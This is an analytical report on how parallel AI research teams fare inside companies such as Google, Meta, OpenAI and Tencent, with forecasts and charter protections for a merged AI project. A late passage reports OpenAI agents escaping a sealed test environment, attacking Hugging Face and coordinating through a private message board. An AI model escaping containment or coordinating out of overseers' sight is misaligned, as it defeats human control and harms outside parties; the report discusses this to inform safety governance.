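Teams inside an AI company have few of the protections that helped Livermore and the two CERN detectors. They usually share one supply of chips and answer to one chief executive. The same would probably be true in a merged project, so companies are the closest comparison available. But the evidence is weaker than for the older cases. Companies write their memos partly for investors, and most independent accounts rely on anonymous staff, some of whom have grievances.

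The table compares four companies. OpenAI's Superalignment team worked on safety and was never a rival to the teams building models, but OpenAI had promised it a fixed amount of compute, so its history is evidence of whether such a promise holds.

| Company | Teams | What was scarce | Trigger for change | Who decided | Independence left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Brain and DeepMind, each with its own language models | Leading researchers and compute | ChatGPT, November 2022 | Sundar Pichai, chief executive | One merged unit |
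| Meta | FAIR, a research laboratory, and a group making models for products | Leading researchers and compute | Poor reception of Llama 4, April 2025 | Mark Zuckerberg, chief executive | FAIR continued with fewer staff |
| OpenAI | Superalignment and the teams building products | Compute | Its two leaders left, May 2024 | OpenAI's management | None as a team |
| Tencent | Several teams making a phone messaging app | Time | Rival apps, late 2010 | Mainly the apps' users | Losing teams went back to other products |

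### Two language-model programmes at Google

Demis Hassabis co-founded DeepMind in 2010 and ran it from London after selling it to Google in 2014. Jeff Dean co-founded Google Brain in the United States in 2011. NDTV's *Google Names Nobel Laurate Demis Hassabis To New AI Role* reports that the two laboratories did their research separately, and The Next Web describes an internal rivalry between them. By 2022 each could independently train a large language model, a system that learns from huge amounts of text to predict what comes next. They were therefore parallel teams, although Google doesn't seem to have planned them as a safeguard.

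In the spring of 2022, DeepMind and Brain published their latest models within about a week of each other. DeepMind's Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that make up a model, and learned from 1.4 trillion tokens, which are words or parts of words. Brain's PaLM had 540 billion parameters but learned from only 780 billion tokens. Chinchilla used less than a quarter as much training compute as PaLM but scored about 68% on a standard test of knowledge, close to PaLM's 69%.

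DeepMind's researchers had trained more than 400 smaller models and concluded that developers were making their models too large and giving them too little text. Their results suggested training on about 20 tokens for each parameter. By that rule, a model of PaLM's size needed about 10.8 trillion tokens, 14 times as many as PaLM got. If Google had put all its compute behind Brain's plan, it might have taken longer to discover how much it was wasting.

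Dean thought having two programmes was wasteful. He told the podcast Latent Space in February 2026 that he had once written a one-page memo calling it "stupid" to fragment Google's resources. Brain, other parts of Google Research and DeepMind were all building large models, which split the company's best people as well as its compute. He proposed one effort to train a single model that could handle text, images and other material from the start. That effort became Gemini. When an interviewer cited a former colleague's view that OpenAI had been willing to bet everything on one approach while everyone at Brain had a compute quota, Dean said he "would somewhat agree".

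Pooling compute makes some sense for full-scale training runs, since two smaller runs may both be worse than one large one. But the Chinchilla result came mostly from cheap experiments, so Google could have had one large programme and still paid a separate group to question its methods. A group inside Brain, however, might not have chosen to test the assumption behind Brain's own flagship model.

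### The merger of April 2023

ChatGPT's release in November 2022 made Google fear for its search business. On 20 April 2023, Pichai merged Brain and DeepMind into Google DeepMind, with Hassabis as chief executive and Dean as chief scientist. *Playing catch up in A.I., Google merges its DeepMind and Brain research* (Alba and Love, 2023) called the merger Google's latest move to avoid falling behind. Hassabis told staff in a memo (Google DeepMind, 2023) that they needed more speed and a simpler way of making decisions.

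Dean mentions Chinchilla's generation of models in his memo, so he probably wrote it in 2022 or early 2023, but it is unclear whether ChatGPT had appeared by then. Some of Google's leaders may have already agreed that two programmes were wasteful before the race gave Pichai a reason to act on that view.

Sifted cites a 2023 estimate that Google's computing infrastructure would be five times as powerful as OpenAI's by the end of that year. If Google still thought it was spreading its resources too thinly, then having plenty of compute does not by itself protect a second team. A bigger training run can use up the compute a second team would have used, and both teams need the same few researchers.

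Both programmes contributed to Gemini, whose name is Latin for "twins". The Decoder quotes Dean explaining that different teams had been working on language models and wanted to start working together. Google released PaLM 2 in May 2023, with a smaller model and more training text than the original PaLM, broadly in line with DeepMind's results. Gemini began replacing it that December. Chinchilla never became a public product, but its method for balancing a model's size against its training data spread throughout the industry.

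The merger therefore kept much of what each team knew but ended their separate models. It also had to reconcile what Victor, in *How Google is Planning to Beat OpenAI*, called "distinct cultures and code". Hassabis announced a Scientific Board with members from across the merging organisations. The board might have preserved some differences of judgement, but its job was to oversee one unit's research, and it had no second model to cite as an alternative.

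A year after the 2023 merger, Google moved the remaining model-building teams in Google Research into Google DeepMind, according to PYMNTS's *Google Reportedly Moving DeepMind From Research to AI Products*. In a note to staff at the time, *Building for our AI future*, Pichai credited the merger with speeding up Gemini and said that unifying the company's AI infrastructure had allowed "smarter compute allocation". The team behind the Gemini app joined Google DeepMind in October 2024, according to Google's *The AI opportunity*. The unit came to build models for all of Google's products, and insiders called it the "engine room", according to Big Technology.

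For a while the merger seemed to work. Gemini 3 topped a widely watched ranking in November 2025, and CMSWire reports that Sam Altman warned OpenAI's staff to expect a difficult period. Big Technology quotes a source at a rival laboratory who praised Google for putting its core technology first. The merger probably helped, but Google also had its own chips and enormous revenue. Nobody can know how two separate programmes would have done with the same advantages.

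Google then fell behind on coding. *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling* (Nolan, 2026) cites an engineer at the company who said the problem began in the summer of 2025, when Google concentrated on protecting search and beating OpenAI at chat. By the time leaders notice such a mistake, the engineer said, "a number of months have passed". A second model team might have prioritized coding, though it might just as easily have followed the same instructions from above. Google had rivals whose models exposed the gap. A merged project with one model team and no outside competitors could take much longer to discover the same mistake.

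### Hassabis and Dean step away

On 5 August 2026 Hassabis stopped running Google DeepMind and became its chairman and the chief scientist of Alphabet, Google's parent company. Koray Kavukcuoglu, the unit's chief technology officer, took over daily operations as a senior vice president under Pichai, and nobody inherited the title of chief executive. Dean left Google the same day to start a company called Discovery Loop with Sanjay Ghemawat, Oriol Vinyals and Quoc Le.

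In a memo published in The Free Press Journal's *'With These Changes We're Going To Keep Driving Our Momentum'*, Pichai presented the change as a way to speed up work on models while Hassabis gives his full attention to "shaping the future of AGI". Hassabis wrote that AGI felt "close at hand" and that he wanted time for the big picture, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* (2026). A Google spokesperson denied that power was moving to the company's headquarters in Mountain View and said the unit would keep separate leadership and research autonomy.

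Three Google DeepMind engineers told Nolan the opposite. They said power was moving from London to Mountain View and that the laboratory was losing some independence by not getting a new chief executive. One called it a "small step" in an existing trend. Another said Google usually responds to poor results with a large reorganisation and "a reallocation of compute and priorities". Gemini 3.5 Pro, the company's next flagship model, had by then missed several release dates.

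Two people familiar with Hassabis's thinking told Albergotti (2026), in *Demis Hassabis was shifting away from DeepMind CEO duties for a year*, that he went willingly. They said he had handed more and more of Gemini to Kavukcuoglu because he preferred science to being a technology executive. Constantin (2026), in *Google moved its AI power to California. Kavukcuoglu now holds it*, contrasts this with an account in which Hassabis had demanded and won more control after a failed image-generation launch in 2024. Alphabet gave no details about what had prompted the changes.

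Hassabis may well have wanted to leave, but the unit may still have lost independence when he did. Kavukcuoglu had gained a direct line to Pichai in June 2025, when he became Google's chief AI architect, according to Reuters' *Google names insider Kavukcuoglu to lead AI-powered product development* (2025). He then moved to California, and oversight of Gemini moved with him. By August 2026 he no longer reported to Hassabis, so the announcement mostly completed a transfer that had taken more than a year.

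Google had already merged its parallel teams in 2023, so this case suggests what can happen to the managers of a merged unit, not to a parallel team. DeepMind's founders had spent years asking Google for a legal structure with more autonomy, and the talks ended in 2021 without one. For a while after the merger, Hassabis gained power as Google moved more of its AI work under him. But his authority came from Pichai, who could also give it to someone else.

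### Meta replaces both of its teams

In 2022, Meta's research laboratory, FAIR, was supporting more than one effort to build a large language model. One team, mostly in the United States, published OPT-175B in May 2022. A smaller team, mostly in Paris, published LLaMA in February 2023. The teams reportedly competed for compute. LLaMA's 13-billion-parameter version beat GPT-3, an OpenAI model more than ten times its size, on most tests. Meta dropped OPT and based its later models on LLaMA. If Meta had allowed only the larger effort in 2022, it would not have had LLaMA to build on.

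Days after LLaMA appeared, Zuckerberg created a group to build generative AI into Meta's products. That group took over the Llama models, and FAIR returned to longer-term research. LeCun argued that language models would never reach human-level intelligence because they learn mainly from text. He wanted systems that learn how the physical world behaves by watching video and predicting the important features of what happens next, rather than every pixel.

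FAIR and the product group were therefore pursuing different routes by 2025, and only the product group had the resources for a full-scale attempt. FAIR's main video model, V-JEPA 2, had 1.2 billion parameters, while the product group was training a language model, Llama 4 Behemoth, with nearly 2 trillion. LeCun's approach may not have needed such a large model at that stage, but it had not been tested at a comparable scale.

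The product group failed first. Meta released two smaller Llama 4 models in April 2025, and many developers were disappointed. The company had entered a specially tuned version in a public ranking, which made the released models look worse when people tried them. It postponed the larger model, Behemoth. In June Meta paid $14.3 billion for 49% of Scale AI, a company that prepares training data, and hired its chief executive, Alexandr Wang. At the end of the month Zuckerberg put all of Meta's AI work under Wang in a new division, Meta Superintelligence Labs.

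When FAIR's rival within Meta struggled, Zuckerberg gave the job of training the company's largest models to a new group, TBD Lab, instead of FAIR. He staffed it largely with researchers he had hired from other companies. In August the division dissolved the old product group's model-building team. FAIR became a source of ideas for TBD Lab's training runs, and LeCun, a Turing Award winner, now worked under Wang.

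In October 2025 Meta cut about 600 jobs from the division, leaving just under 3,000 people. The cuts affected FAIR and several other teams but spared TBD Lab. Wang told staff that a smaller organisation would need fewer conversations to reach a decision. Money was clearly not the main constraint, because Meta had offered some researchers pay packages reportedly worth more than $100 million that summer. Zuckerberg seems to have lost confidence in the people responsible for Llama 4, as LeCun later said publicly, and to have decided that Meta could catch up faster by concentrating on a new team.

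LeCun announced in November 2025 that he was leaving to pursue his approach at a new company, Advanced Machine Intelligence, which raised about $1 billion the following March. By August 2026 Meta's models ranked above Google's strongest released model, according to the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, whose chief executive spoke to Nolan. Concentrating on TBD Lab may have helped, but Meta had also hired new researchers and bought more compute, so its recovery is weak evidence against keeping FAIR's route. Language-model rankings are also little help in judging whether LeCun is right, since he expects the limits of those models to appear in other kinds of work.

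Meta's leadership lost faith in the company's front-runner but still didn't turn to FAIR, the team it already had. This is more complicated than a front-runner absorbing its rival's resources. FAIR had not worked on large-scale language models for two years, so it would have needed new staff and a great deal of compute to take over. It had kept its own research agenda but was no longer a usable backup for the product group.

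### A promise of compute at OpenAI

OpenAI announced the Superalignment team in July 2023 to work out how people could control AI systems much more intelligent than themselves. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jan Leike, its head of alignment (making AI systems do what people intend), led the team. OpenAI pledged to give it, over the next four years, 20% of the compute the company had secured by the time of the announcement. This was a generous minimum, but OpenAI had apparently committed to it only in a public announcement and not in a contract.

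The pledge's wording was ambiguous. If "to date" fixed the amount at July 2023 levels, the team's share would shrink as OpenAI bought more chips. For example, if OpenAI's compute tripled every year (a hypothetical rate), a fifth of the 2023 supply would be 6.7% of the total after one year and 2.2% after two. The pledge could also mean a total to be used over four years, averaging 5% of the 2023 supply a year. Managers could then give the team very little at first and say the rest would come later.

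The team did not last long enough for the difference to matter much. Sutskever and Leike both left in May 2024, and OpenAI disbanded it within days, about ten months after announcing it. Leike wrote that the team had been "sailing against the wind" and had sometimes struggled to get compute. People familiar with its work told Fortune that OpenAI had repeatedly refused its requests for compute and that it never came close to receiving a fifth. These accounts come mostly from people who had left or were unhappy, but OpenAI has apparently never published figures that would refute them.

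OpenAI said it would integrate the work into its other research teams, with John Schulman, another co-founder, leading it. Some of the research continued, but there was no longer a separate team with its own leaders and its own claim on the chips. Anyone who wanted to run a large safety experiment had to persuade managers who were also responsible for training new models. Schulman left for Anthropic, a rival AI company, in August.

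The team had also lost its main sponsor. In November 2023 Sutskever, as a member of OpenAI's board, voted to remove Altman as chief executive. Altman returned five days later and Sutskever left the board. Sutskever was the person best placed to insist on the compute pledge, but after losing that power struggle he would have found it hard to enforce. Leike's complaint suggests that the team's requests for chips also competed with products that had customers waiting. The pledge named nobody outside the company who could check the allocation.

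This is only one case, and a safety team may be easier to cut than a team building a rival model, because it has no product to sell. But Superalignment needed much less compute than a second full-scale model would. The promise to give it a fifth of one year's supply failed, and a promise to give a parallel team half of the supply every year would be harder to keep.

### OpenAI's code red

Gemini 3 alarmed OpenAI much as ChatGPT had alarmed Google. In December 2025 Altman reportedly declared a "code red" and told staff to concentrate on improving ChatGPT. He postponed work on advertising, shopping and health assistants, and Pulse, a daily personal briefing feature, and encouraged people to transfer temporarily to the main effort. The postponed projects were mostly separate products, so the episode is evidence of how quickly a company can move its staff when a rival gets ahead, but it doesn't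 show what happens to a second team with the same goal.

Some signs suggest that OpenAI's research also narrowed in 2026. Jerry Tworek, who had led work on its reasoning models, left in January and said he wanted to explore research that was hard to do there. In February, current and former employees told the Financial Times that projects outside the main language models had trouble getting compute. Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, disputed this and said fundamental research still took most of the company's compute. Both accounts could be true, since a company can devote most of its compute to research while concentrating that research on one approach.

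In March OpenAI announced it would close Sora, its video-making app, as it concentrated on coding and business customers. Video models use a lot of compute, so closing the app freed some for other work. But Sora was a different product from ChatGPT, and OpenAI could reasonably decide it was not worth its cost.

### Internal races at Tencent

Tencent, a Chinese technology company, is the best-known counterexample. It has often let several internal teams build the same kind of product, which its staff call horse racing. When smartphone messaging apps began to spread in late 2010, Tencent already owned QQ, a very popular messaging service for computers. Several teams (most accounts say three) started work on a new phone app. One was a group of roughly ten people in Guangzhou under Allen Zhang, who had run Tencent's email service. They built WeChat in about two months and released it in January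 2011.

WeChat won, and its rivals inside Tencent did not last long as separate projects, probably only months. Histories of the contest rarely give the losing apps' names or exact closing dates, because almost all of them are written to explain WeChat's success. Most people on the losing teams had other work to go to. QQ's mobile team, often named as one of the competitors, went on running QQ's own phone app, which still exists. Tencent gave Zhang's group its own division in 2014, well after users had chosen WeChat.

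Games provide a better-documented example. In February 2018, two Tencent studios released separate mobile versions of *PlayerUnknown's Battlegrounds*, a popular shooting game, on the same day in China. Tencent released the LightSpeed & Quantum studio's version worldwide the next month, and it became far more successful than the other. The losing studio, TiMi, stayed open. It already had *Honor of Kings*, one of the world's most profitable games, and in 2019 it released *Call of Duty: Mobile*. TiMi could withstand the loss because a single contest was only a small part of its business.

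These races were also cheap. A team could be ten people working for two months, and even a mobile game costs far less than training a frontier AI model. Tencent could release both products and let users choose, so executives didn't have to guess. Like Nelson's cheap prototypes, these races support letting AI teams compete on small models, but they give little reason to expect that two teams would each get a full-scale training run.

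Even Tencent found duplication costly. In 2018 it reorganised its business groups and set up a committee to get them to share technical infrastructure, after different groups had spent years building similar tools for themselves. It kept several game studios, but no longer wanted each part of the business to build everything separately.

### Leaving to continue the work

When an AI company drops an approach, its supporters can try to continue it elsewhere. Anthropic is the most important example. Dario Amodei and several colleagues left OpenAI after disagreements about the direction of its work and founded Anthropic in 2021. By 2026 it was competing with OpenAI at the frontier. Their departure removed some of OpenAI's ability to question itself, but it also led to another full-scale team.

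Researchers have also left companies that were slow to use their ideas. Noam Shazeer helped build a chatbot at Google that the company declined to release, so he left in 2021 and co-founded Character.AI. In 2024 Google paid billions of dollars to bring him and some of his researchers back. He became one of Gemini's leaders, then left for OpenAI in June 2026.

Leike resigned from OpenAI and joined Anthropic less than two weeks later, where he continued his alignment research. Sutskever founded Safe Superintelligence in June 2024. Arthur Mensch, who had worked on Chinchilla at DeepMind, and Guillaume Lample and Timothée Lacroix, who had worked on LLaMA at Meta, had left earlier and founded the French company Mistral in April 2023.

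Investors have opened this route to many more teams. *What are AI neolabs and why are they betting on safe superintelligence?* (Singh, October 2026) reports that The Economist counted 29 "neolabs", or new AI research laboratories, which were founded over two years and had raised a combined $23 billion. It adds that fewer than 35% had a commercial product and slightly more than half had published code. Safe Superintelligence had raised $8 billion in total. Thinking Machines Lab, founded by OpenAI's former chief technology officer, Mira Murati, had raised $2 billion and launched a service for customising AI models.

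Many founders leave for money or freedom, so the 29 cases are not all dropped approaches that found a home. Mistral's founders, for example, built the same kind of model as their former employers. One Google DeepMind employee told Nolan that colleagues were leaving for companies that had not yet gone public, hoping for large gains when they did. LeCun more clearly took a neglected approach with him, since he had argued for it against Meta's main strategy for years. David Silver, a longtime DeepMind researcher who left in early 2026, may be another example. His new company, Ineffable Intelligence, aims to build AI that learns mainly from its own experience instead of from human text.

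The sums are also small compared with the cost of full-scale training. Forethought expects a single run to cost $1 trillion by the end of the decade, and all 29 laboratories together have raised about 2% of that. This may be enough to develop an approach until a richer company wants it. Few of the laboratories could become a full parallel team without raising far more money, although Anthropic also started small.

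Some teams that leave to form their own companies still depend on their former employer. *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Alphabet is a founding investor in Discovery Loop and will supply its cloud computing. Dean said that working outside a public company would let the team make decisions that were not purely in its financial interest. The Decoder's *Google Deepmind loses both its CEO and chief scientist* says the founders plan to automate machine-learning experiments first and other scientific research later. Alphabet gets access to the founders' ideas without managing their team. This costs less than a second team inside Google DeepMind, but Alphabet has lost four of its most experienced people.

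When people can easily leave an organisation, debate inside it can weaken. *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), by the economist Albert Hirschman, describes how this happened to the Nigerian railways. When shippers could switch to lorries, those who cared most about good service left first, and they were also the customers most likely to complain effectively. AI companies may have a similar problem once a consensus forms and the second team's best researchers start to leave. After LeCun's departure, Meta had fewer senior people willing to argue publicly that it was on the wrong path.

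But the threat to leave can also make managers listen. Managers who refuse a valued researcher compute know that a competitor or investor may offer it. The threat is credible for many AI researchers because California generally does not enforce agreements that stop people from joining a competitor. Google offered some of its staff large retention payments in 2026, according to Nolan. It could also have offered some of them a separate project, and companies presumably do this more often than anyone reports.

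A consolidated project with a monopoly would remove most of this pressure. Forethought's design bans outside training, so a researcher who left could not start the next Anthropic. Investors would have little reason to fund a company that could never train a competitive model, and the project's security rules might prevent people from using what they had learned there. The project's leaders could then refuse compute to a second team with little risk that anyone would prove them wrong.

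Universities and small companies could still publish theories and train small models below the limit for frontier training, and the project could later adopt an idea that worked, as Groves adopted thermal diffusion. This would help approaches that show their value at small scale, as Chinchilla's rule did. It would help an approach like LeCun's much less if its advantage appears only at large scale. He already had a small model and an income at Meta, and he left to get the resources for a bigger attempt.

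## A forecast for a merged AI project

Without special protection, a second team in a merged AI project probably has, on average, about a one in five chance of surviving for two years. The chance is perhaps 45% with plenty of compute and no deadline, and closer to 10% in a race for scarce chips. These figures and the other forecasts below are judgements, because the historical cases are few and were not chosen at random.

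### What counts as survival

Two years after the merger, a second team has survived if it meets all of these conditions:

- It trains its own base model from scratch. A base model is the product of the first and largest stage of training, before developers adapt it to particular uses.
- It controls at least a tenth of the project's training compute.
- It can report a dissenting safety finding directly to the governing board, without permission from the front-runner's managers.

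A team that builds on the front-runner's model instead of training its own would inherit any hidden flaw in that model. An auditor could check the project's records to see whether the team trained its own model, and should count the processor-hours the team used over the past six months, since it may never have received the computing time it was allocated. The team's access to the board is harder to verify if nobody has had a finding to report. The auditor could ask the team to send the board a trial report and see whether anyone stops it.

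A tenth of the project's compute is a low threshold. If the project's compute triples every year, a tenth of it is about what the whole project had two years earlier, so a team at the threshold could train a model about as large as the project's best from that time. That is probably enough for a serious check on the leading team but not for a good backup, so some teams that meet the threshold could not finish the project's work alone.

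The date also matters, because the second team in the earlier example of gradual decline would still have 10.5% of the compute after 21 months but only 8.4% after two years. If the favoured team changes in the meantime, the test applies to whichever team the leadership does not favour at the end.

The forecasts assume that the project starts with at least two teams able to train a frontier model, that a single leadership controls the compute, and that the charter allows but does not require a second team.

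### What is different about AI

Large training runs are hard to divide because thousands of processors have to work closely together for weeks or months. Under the compute-splitting rule, two teams with half the supply each are often worse than one team with all of it. The leadership could let the teams take turns. A team allotted a tenth of the year's supply could have the whole supply for a little over five weeks, which would be easier to schedule than a permanent division. But turns are easy to postpone, and a front-runner in the middle of a promising run will always have a reason to ask for a few more weeks.

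AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks with little supervision, may make research labour much cheaper while compute stays scarce. A second team could then get by with fewer people, but the saving may be small. If salaries were a fifth of the second team's cost and agents did all that work for free, the cost in the backup rule's example would drop from 10 to 8, and the break-even point would rise only from p = 0.8 to p = 0.84. Agents also need processors to run on, so their labour isn't free if chips are short.

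Abundant AI labour could even hurt the second team. A front-runner with too few researchers cannot make good use of every extra chip, so its managers have less reason to want the second team's share of the compute. Once agents can design and run as many experiments as the hardware allows, the front-runner can use all the compute it can get, which gives its managers more reason to want that share.

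The two teams may also come to depend on the same agents. If the front-runner's model is the best available, the second team will want to use it for writing code, analysing results and perhaps checking for flaws. Both teams would then rely on one model for much of their thinking. A flaw in that model could affect the work of the team that was supposed to find it. The second team could still pass the survival test, because it could train a base model from scratch with code that the front-runner's agents wrote.

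### How long a leader stays in front

The case for concentrating on the front-runner is weaker if no one leads for long. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines results from more than 50 benchmarks into a capabilities index. OpenAI's GPT-4 led the index for 352 days. Between February 2024, when Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus overtook GPT-4, and June 2026, the leading model changed 17 times, and the median time in the lead was about seven weeks.

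Many of these changes were between models from the same company. A later table from Epoch AI lists the developer of each record-setting model. Nine of its 17 changes moved the lead to another company, and in the other eight OpenAI replaced its own model. OpenAI led for about 80% of the time between February 2024 and June 2026.

Some of the leads were also too small to mean much, because Epoch counts any improvement in the estimated score as a change. In one edition of its data, GPT-5.5 Pro is 0.3 points above Claude Fable 5, and in the later one it is about 0.8 points below. The margin of error is several points either way.

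The count applies only partly to teams inside one project, mainly because companies own their resources. OpenAI kept its chips when Google took the lead in November 2025, and it retook the lead 23 days later. In a merged project, a team that fell behind could lose the compute it needed to catch up, so the lead would probably change hands less often. There would also be fewer chances for a change with two teams than with half a dozen companies. But teams that share their discoveries might stay closer together, which would make small lead changes more frequent and less informative.

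The count still gives a project's leaders a reason not to choose a team by who is ahead on a single day. According to Epoch's later table, the company that led on any given day had about a two-thirds chance of leading 90 days later, so leaders who kept only the team in front would have had roughly a one in three chance of closing the one that would have led by then. This should make it harder for leaders to reach a consensus when there is no deadline, and it adds perhaps five percentage points to the forecast for a project with ample compute. It adds little to the other forecasts, because leaders short of time or money often have to choose before the lead changes again.

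### Four situations

The table breaks each forecast into the three conditions. Each percentage after the first in a row assumes the team has met the conditions to the left. The chance of survival is the product of the three percentages, rounded to the nearest 5%.

| Situation | Keeps a tenth of the compute | Trains its own base model | Can reach the board | Chance of survival | Plausible range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
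| Ample compute, no deadline | 65% | 85% | 80% | 45% | 30–60% |
| Scarce compute and a deadline | 20% | 70% | 70% | 10% | 5–20% |
| A rival state close behind | 30% | 80% | 65% | 15% | 5–30% |
| Budget cuts after a first success | 40% | 60% | 90% | 20% | 10–35% |

If the project has ample compute and no deadline, parallel teams will most likely merge into the leading one. Google had more compute than its rivals and still merged its two language-model programmes, partly because both needed the same people. Spare compute also tends not to last, since the leading team can usually propose a larger run that would use it.

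Google had never asked its two laboratories to check each other, but the founders of a merged project might want their teams to do so. Livermore survived three failed tests while budgets were growing, and CERN kept both of its large detectors. Livermore and the detector teams had separate managers or funders, which this forecast does not assume, so 45% seems high enough.

If compute is scarce and a deadline is close, the second team will most likely lose its compute gradually while its members move to supporting work. The leadership may never decide to close the team. Each transfer will look temporary, and the front-runner's managers will be able to name an immediate use for the chips. NASA cut its lunar lander programme from three companies to one when its budget was fixed and its deadline was tight. OpenAI's Superalignment team reportedly never came close to receiving the compute it had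 been promised.

The second team's best hope in this situation is that the front-runner fails while there is still time to change course. Los Alamos moved most of its staff to implosion after the plutonium gun failed with a year to go. A failure two months before the deadline would probably come too late to help the second team.

Under pressure from a rival state, the government would probably be willing to pay for more computing capacity, so the forecast for parallel teams is slightly better than with a fixed supply. Operation Warp Speed kept six vaccine candidates by paying to expand production. But new data centres take time to build, and the lead over the rival may be short. According to Epoch AI, Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to fourteen months. Leaders who think they are seven months ahead would not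 wait a year for more chips. The most likely outcome is an order for all the teams to work on the leading model.

The order could rest on a mistake. American leaders built the atomic bomb partly because they feared a German one. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2022) recounts that Hitler had decided against a crash programme in June 1942, when his advisers thought a bomb would take three to four years. In *AGI Rideout* (2026), an interview with two RAND analysts, David Frelinger warns of "self-induced fears" about what AGI will do. A false belief that the rival is close endangers the second team as much as a true one. If leaders learned the truth, they could slow the project down, but they would then have to rebuild whatever they had closed.

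Security could also count against the second team. Forethought expects a single Western project to be harder to steal from than several, but thinks it might provoke earlier and more serious attacks. A second team with its own model and site would give the project more to defend and another security system that could fail. Security staff will also want fewer people to know about a serious flaw, which is the main reason the team has only a 65% chance of reaching the board in the table. But security staff have one good reason to keep the team, which is that a second site would let the project continue if sabotage disabled the first.

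The rivalry might ease. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) models the race as a set of games and finds that shared dangers, such as misuse or loss of control of the technology, could create conditions for cooperation. If the rivalry did ease, the second team's chances of survival would move closer to what they would be in a project with no deadline.

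Budget cuts after a first success would most likely turn the second team into a testing or product group. The project would keep its members and give them useful work, but they would no longer train a base model. The other wartime enrichment plants closed once gaseous diffusion could replace them, and Congress stopped funding the second F-35 engine when the first seemed to be working. Livermore did better after the Cold War because someone still had to check Los Alamos's warheads. A released AI model would need checking too, so the second team may keep its access to the board while losing most of its compute.

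It may be hard to say when an AI project has had its first success. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* points out that a country either has nuclear weapons or does not, whereas AI's strategic value is a matter of degree. Leaders who want to cut the second team could therefore declare success early. Leaders could also keep raising the goal, and then the cuts might never come, especially if the model brings in money.

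The overall figure of one in five depends on how likely each situation is. The weights are 15% for ample compute without a deadline, 35% for scarce compute with a deadline, 30% for a rival state and 20% for cuts after success. These weights are also judgements. Raising the weight on ample compute to 40%, and reducing the others in proportion, would raise the overall chance that parallel teams survive to only about 26%.

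### Protections, and how to get around them

The founders could write protections into the project's charter. The next table gives the central forecast with each protection alone and with all of them together. Under a required cross-check, the project may not deploy a model until the second team has examined it and reported to the board.

| Protection | Ample compute | Scarce compute, deadline | Rival state | Cuts after success | How leaders could evade it |
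|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45% | 10% | 15% | 20% | |
| Funding floor | 60% | 20% | 25% | 35% | Supply old chips, count testing as training, or invoke an emergency clause |
| Outside sponsor | 55% | 15% | 20% | 35% | Offer the sponsor something it wants more, or wait for its leaders to change |
| Required cross-check | 55% | 15% | 20% | 40% | Hand the check to a small testing group, or use the model internally and say it is not deployed |
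| Separate management | 60% | 15% | 20% | 25% | Appoint a compliant director, or control hiring and software centrally |
| All four | 80% | 40% | 45% | 65% | Amend the charter |

A funding floor helps most when compute is scarce, because losing compute is then the most likely way for the second team to end. The floor would have to be worded precisely. A guaranteed tenth should mean a tenth of the processor-hours on current chips, measured over a fixed period, with the second team choosing what to run.

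Whoever guarantees compute to a second team must also be able to provide it. An opinion piece in the South China Morning Post describes the US government as a "mere tenant" in the Genesis Mission, a programme that combines Energy Department resources with those of technology companies. The wartime government, by contrast, was in charge of its bomb project. A government that rents its compute can promise a second team only what the rental contract allows. If companies still own the data centres after a merger, the guaranteed minimum should be in their contracts as well as in the charter.

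A required cross-check helps the second team most after the front-runner succeeds, when a team kept only as a backup is worth least. The word "deployment" leaves a gap in the rule, because a project could use a flawed model for months to write code and design its successor without releasing it to anyone outside. The rule would be stronger if it applied before the project gave the model any important internal job. It should also require the second team to have trained a comparable model. Otherwise, the leadership could satisfy the rule more cheaply with a few testers.

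An outside sponsor helps protect parallel teams from budget cuts but is less useful in an emergency, when the sponsor may agree that everyone should work on one model. Separate management works best when there is time to argue, because the danger then is a merger of the teams, and a director with an independent position can refuse to propose one. In a race, the governing board can overrule the director.

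The protections work better together because each makes another harder to evade. If a project met its compute guarantee with four-year-old chips, an independent director would notice and a sponsor could complain in public. Even with all four protections, a project would be more likely than not to lose its second team if compute were scarce and a deadline close. The people who wrote the charter can usually suspend it, and they would be most tempted to do so in a real emergency. Forethought's design for an international project requires more than a simple majority for major decisions, and closing a parallel team or cutting it below its floor could count as one.

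### Does the nuclear comparison hold?

Many of the cases behind these forecasts come from nuclear projects, so objections to comparing AI with nuclear weapons also apply to the forecasts. *The Manhattan Project Mindset* (Gibbons, September 2026) examines this comparison as it applies to authority over dangerous decisions, the safety of the technology, and the idea of a new Manhattan Project.

The American president alone can order a nuclear launch, and the heads of AI companies alone decide whether to release a model that could eventually harm millions of people. Gibbons finds the comparison helpful as a warning about leaving such decisions to one person. She argues that it fails on accountability, because voters choose the president, Congress can impeach him, and officers can refuse an unlawful order. AI executives have no democratic mandate and answer mainly to investors.

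This suggests that the historical cases overstate a second team's chances of survival in a merged AI project. Congress could fund an engine that the Pentagon wanted to cancel, and the head of Los Alamos could not close Livermore because it answered to other people. If a merged project inherits a company's structure, with one chief executive who controls both compute and staff careers, fewer people will be able to block a decision to close the second team. The forecasts already assume a single leadership. A project that also lacked a working board should be at the bottom of each range, and would fail the survival test if the second team had nobody to report to.

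Gibbons also compares how nuclear weapons and AI are kept safe. The US military's standard for nuclear weapons is "surety", meaning that they are safe, secure and under control. Armed guards protect them, and other systems prevent anyone from using them without permission. AI companies, by contrast, make money by spreading their models quickly and widely. As an example of how hard control can be, Gibbons cites OpenAI agents that escaped from a supposedly sealed test environment in July 2026 and attacked the company Hugging Face. The agents had set up their own message board and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files.

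Livermore could take years to review a Los Alamos warhead that was sitting in storage. A second AI team might have only weeks before a model's planned release, and millions of people might use the model soon afterwards. The warhead also could not interfere with Livermore, whereas one AI team's agents might reach the other's data or tools if the teams share a network, as OpenAI's agents reached outside systems. The second team would therefore need separate computer systems as well as separate managers, and a leadership trying to save money would be reluctant to pay for them. But such escapes also strengthen the case for a second team, because they show the board that the front-runner's safeguards can fail. Since the added expense makes the team less likely to survive and the escapes make it more likely, these effects justify wide ranges more than a change to the central figures.

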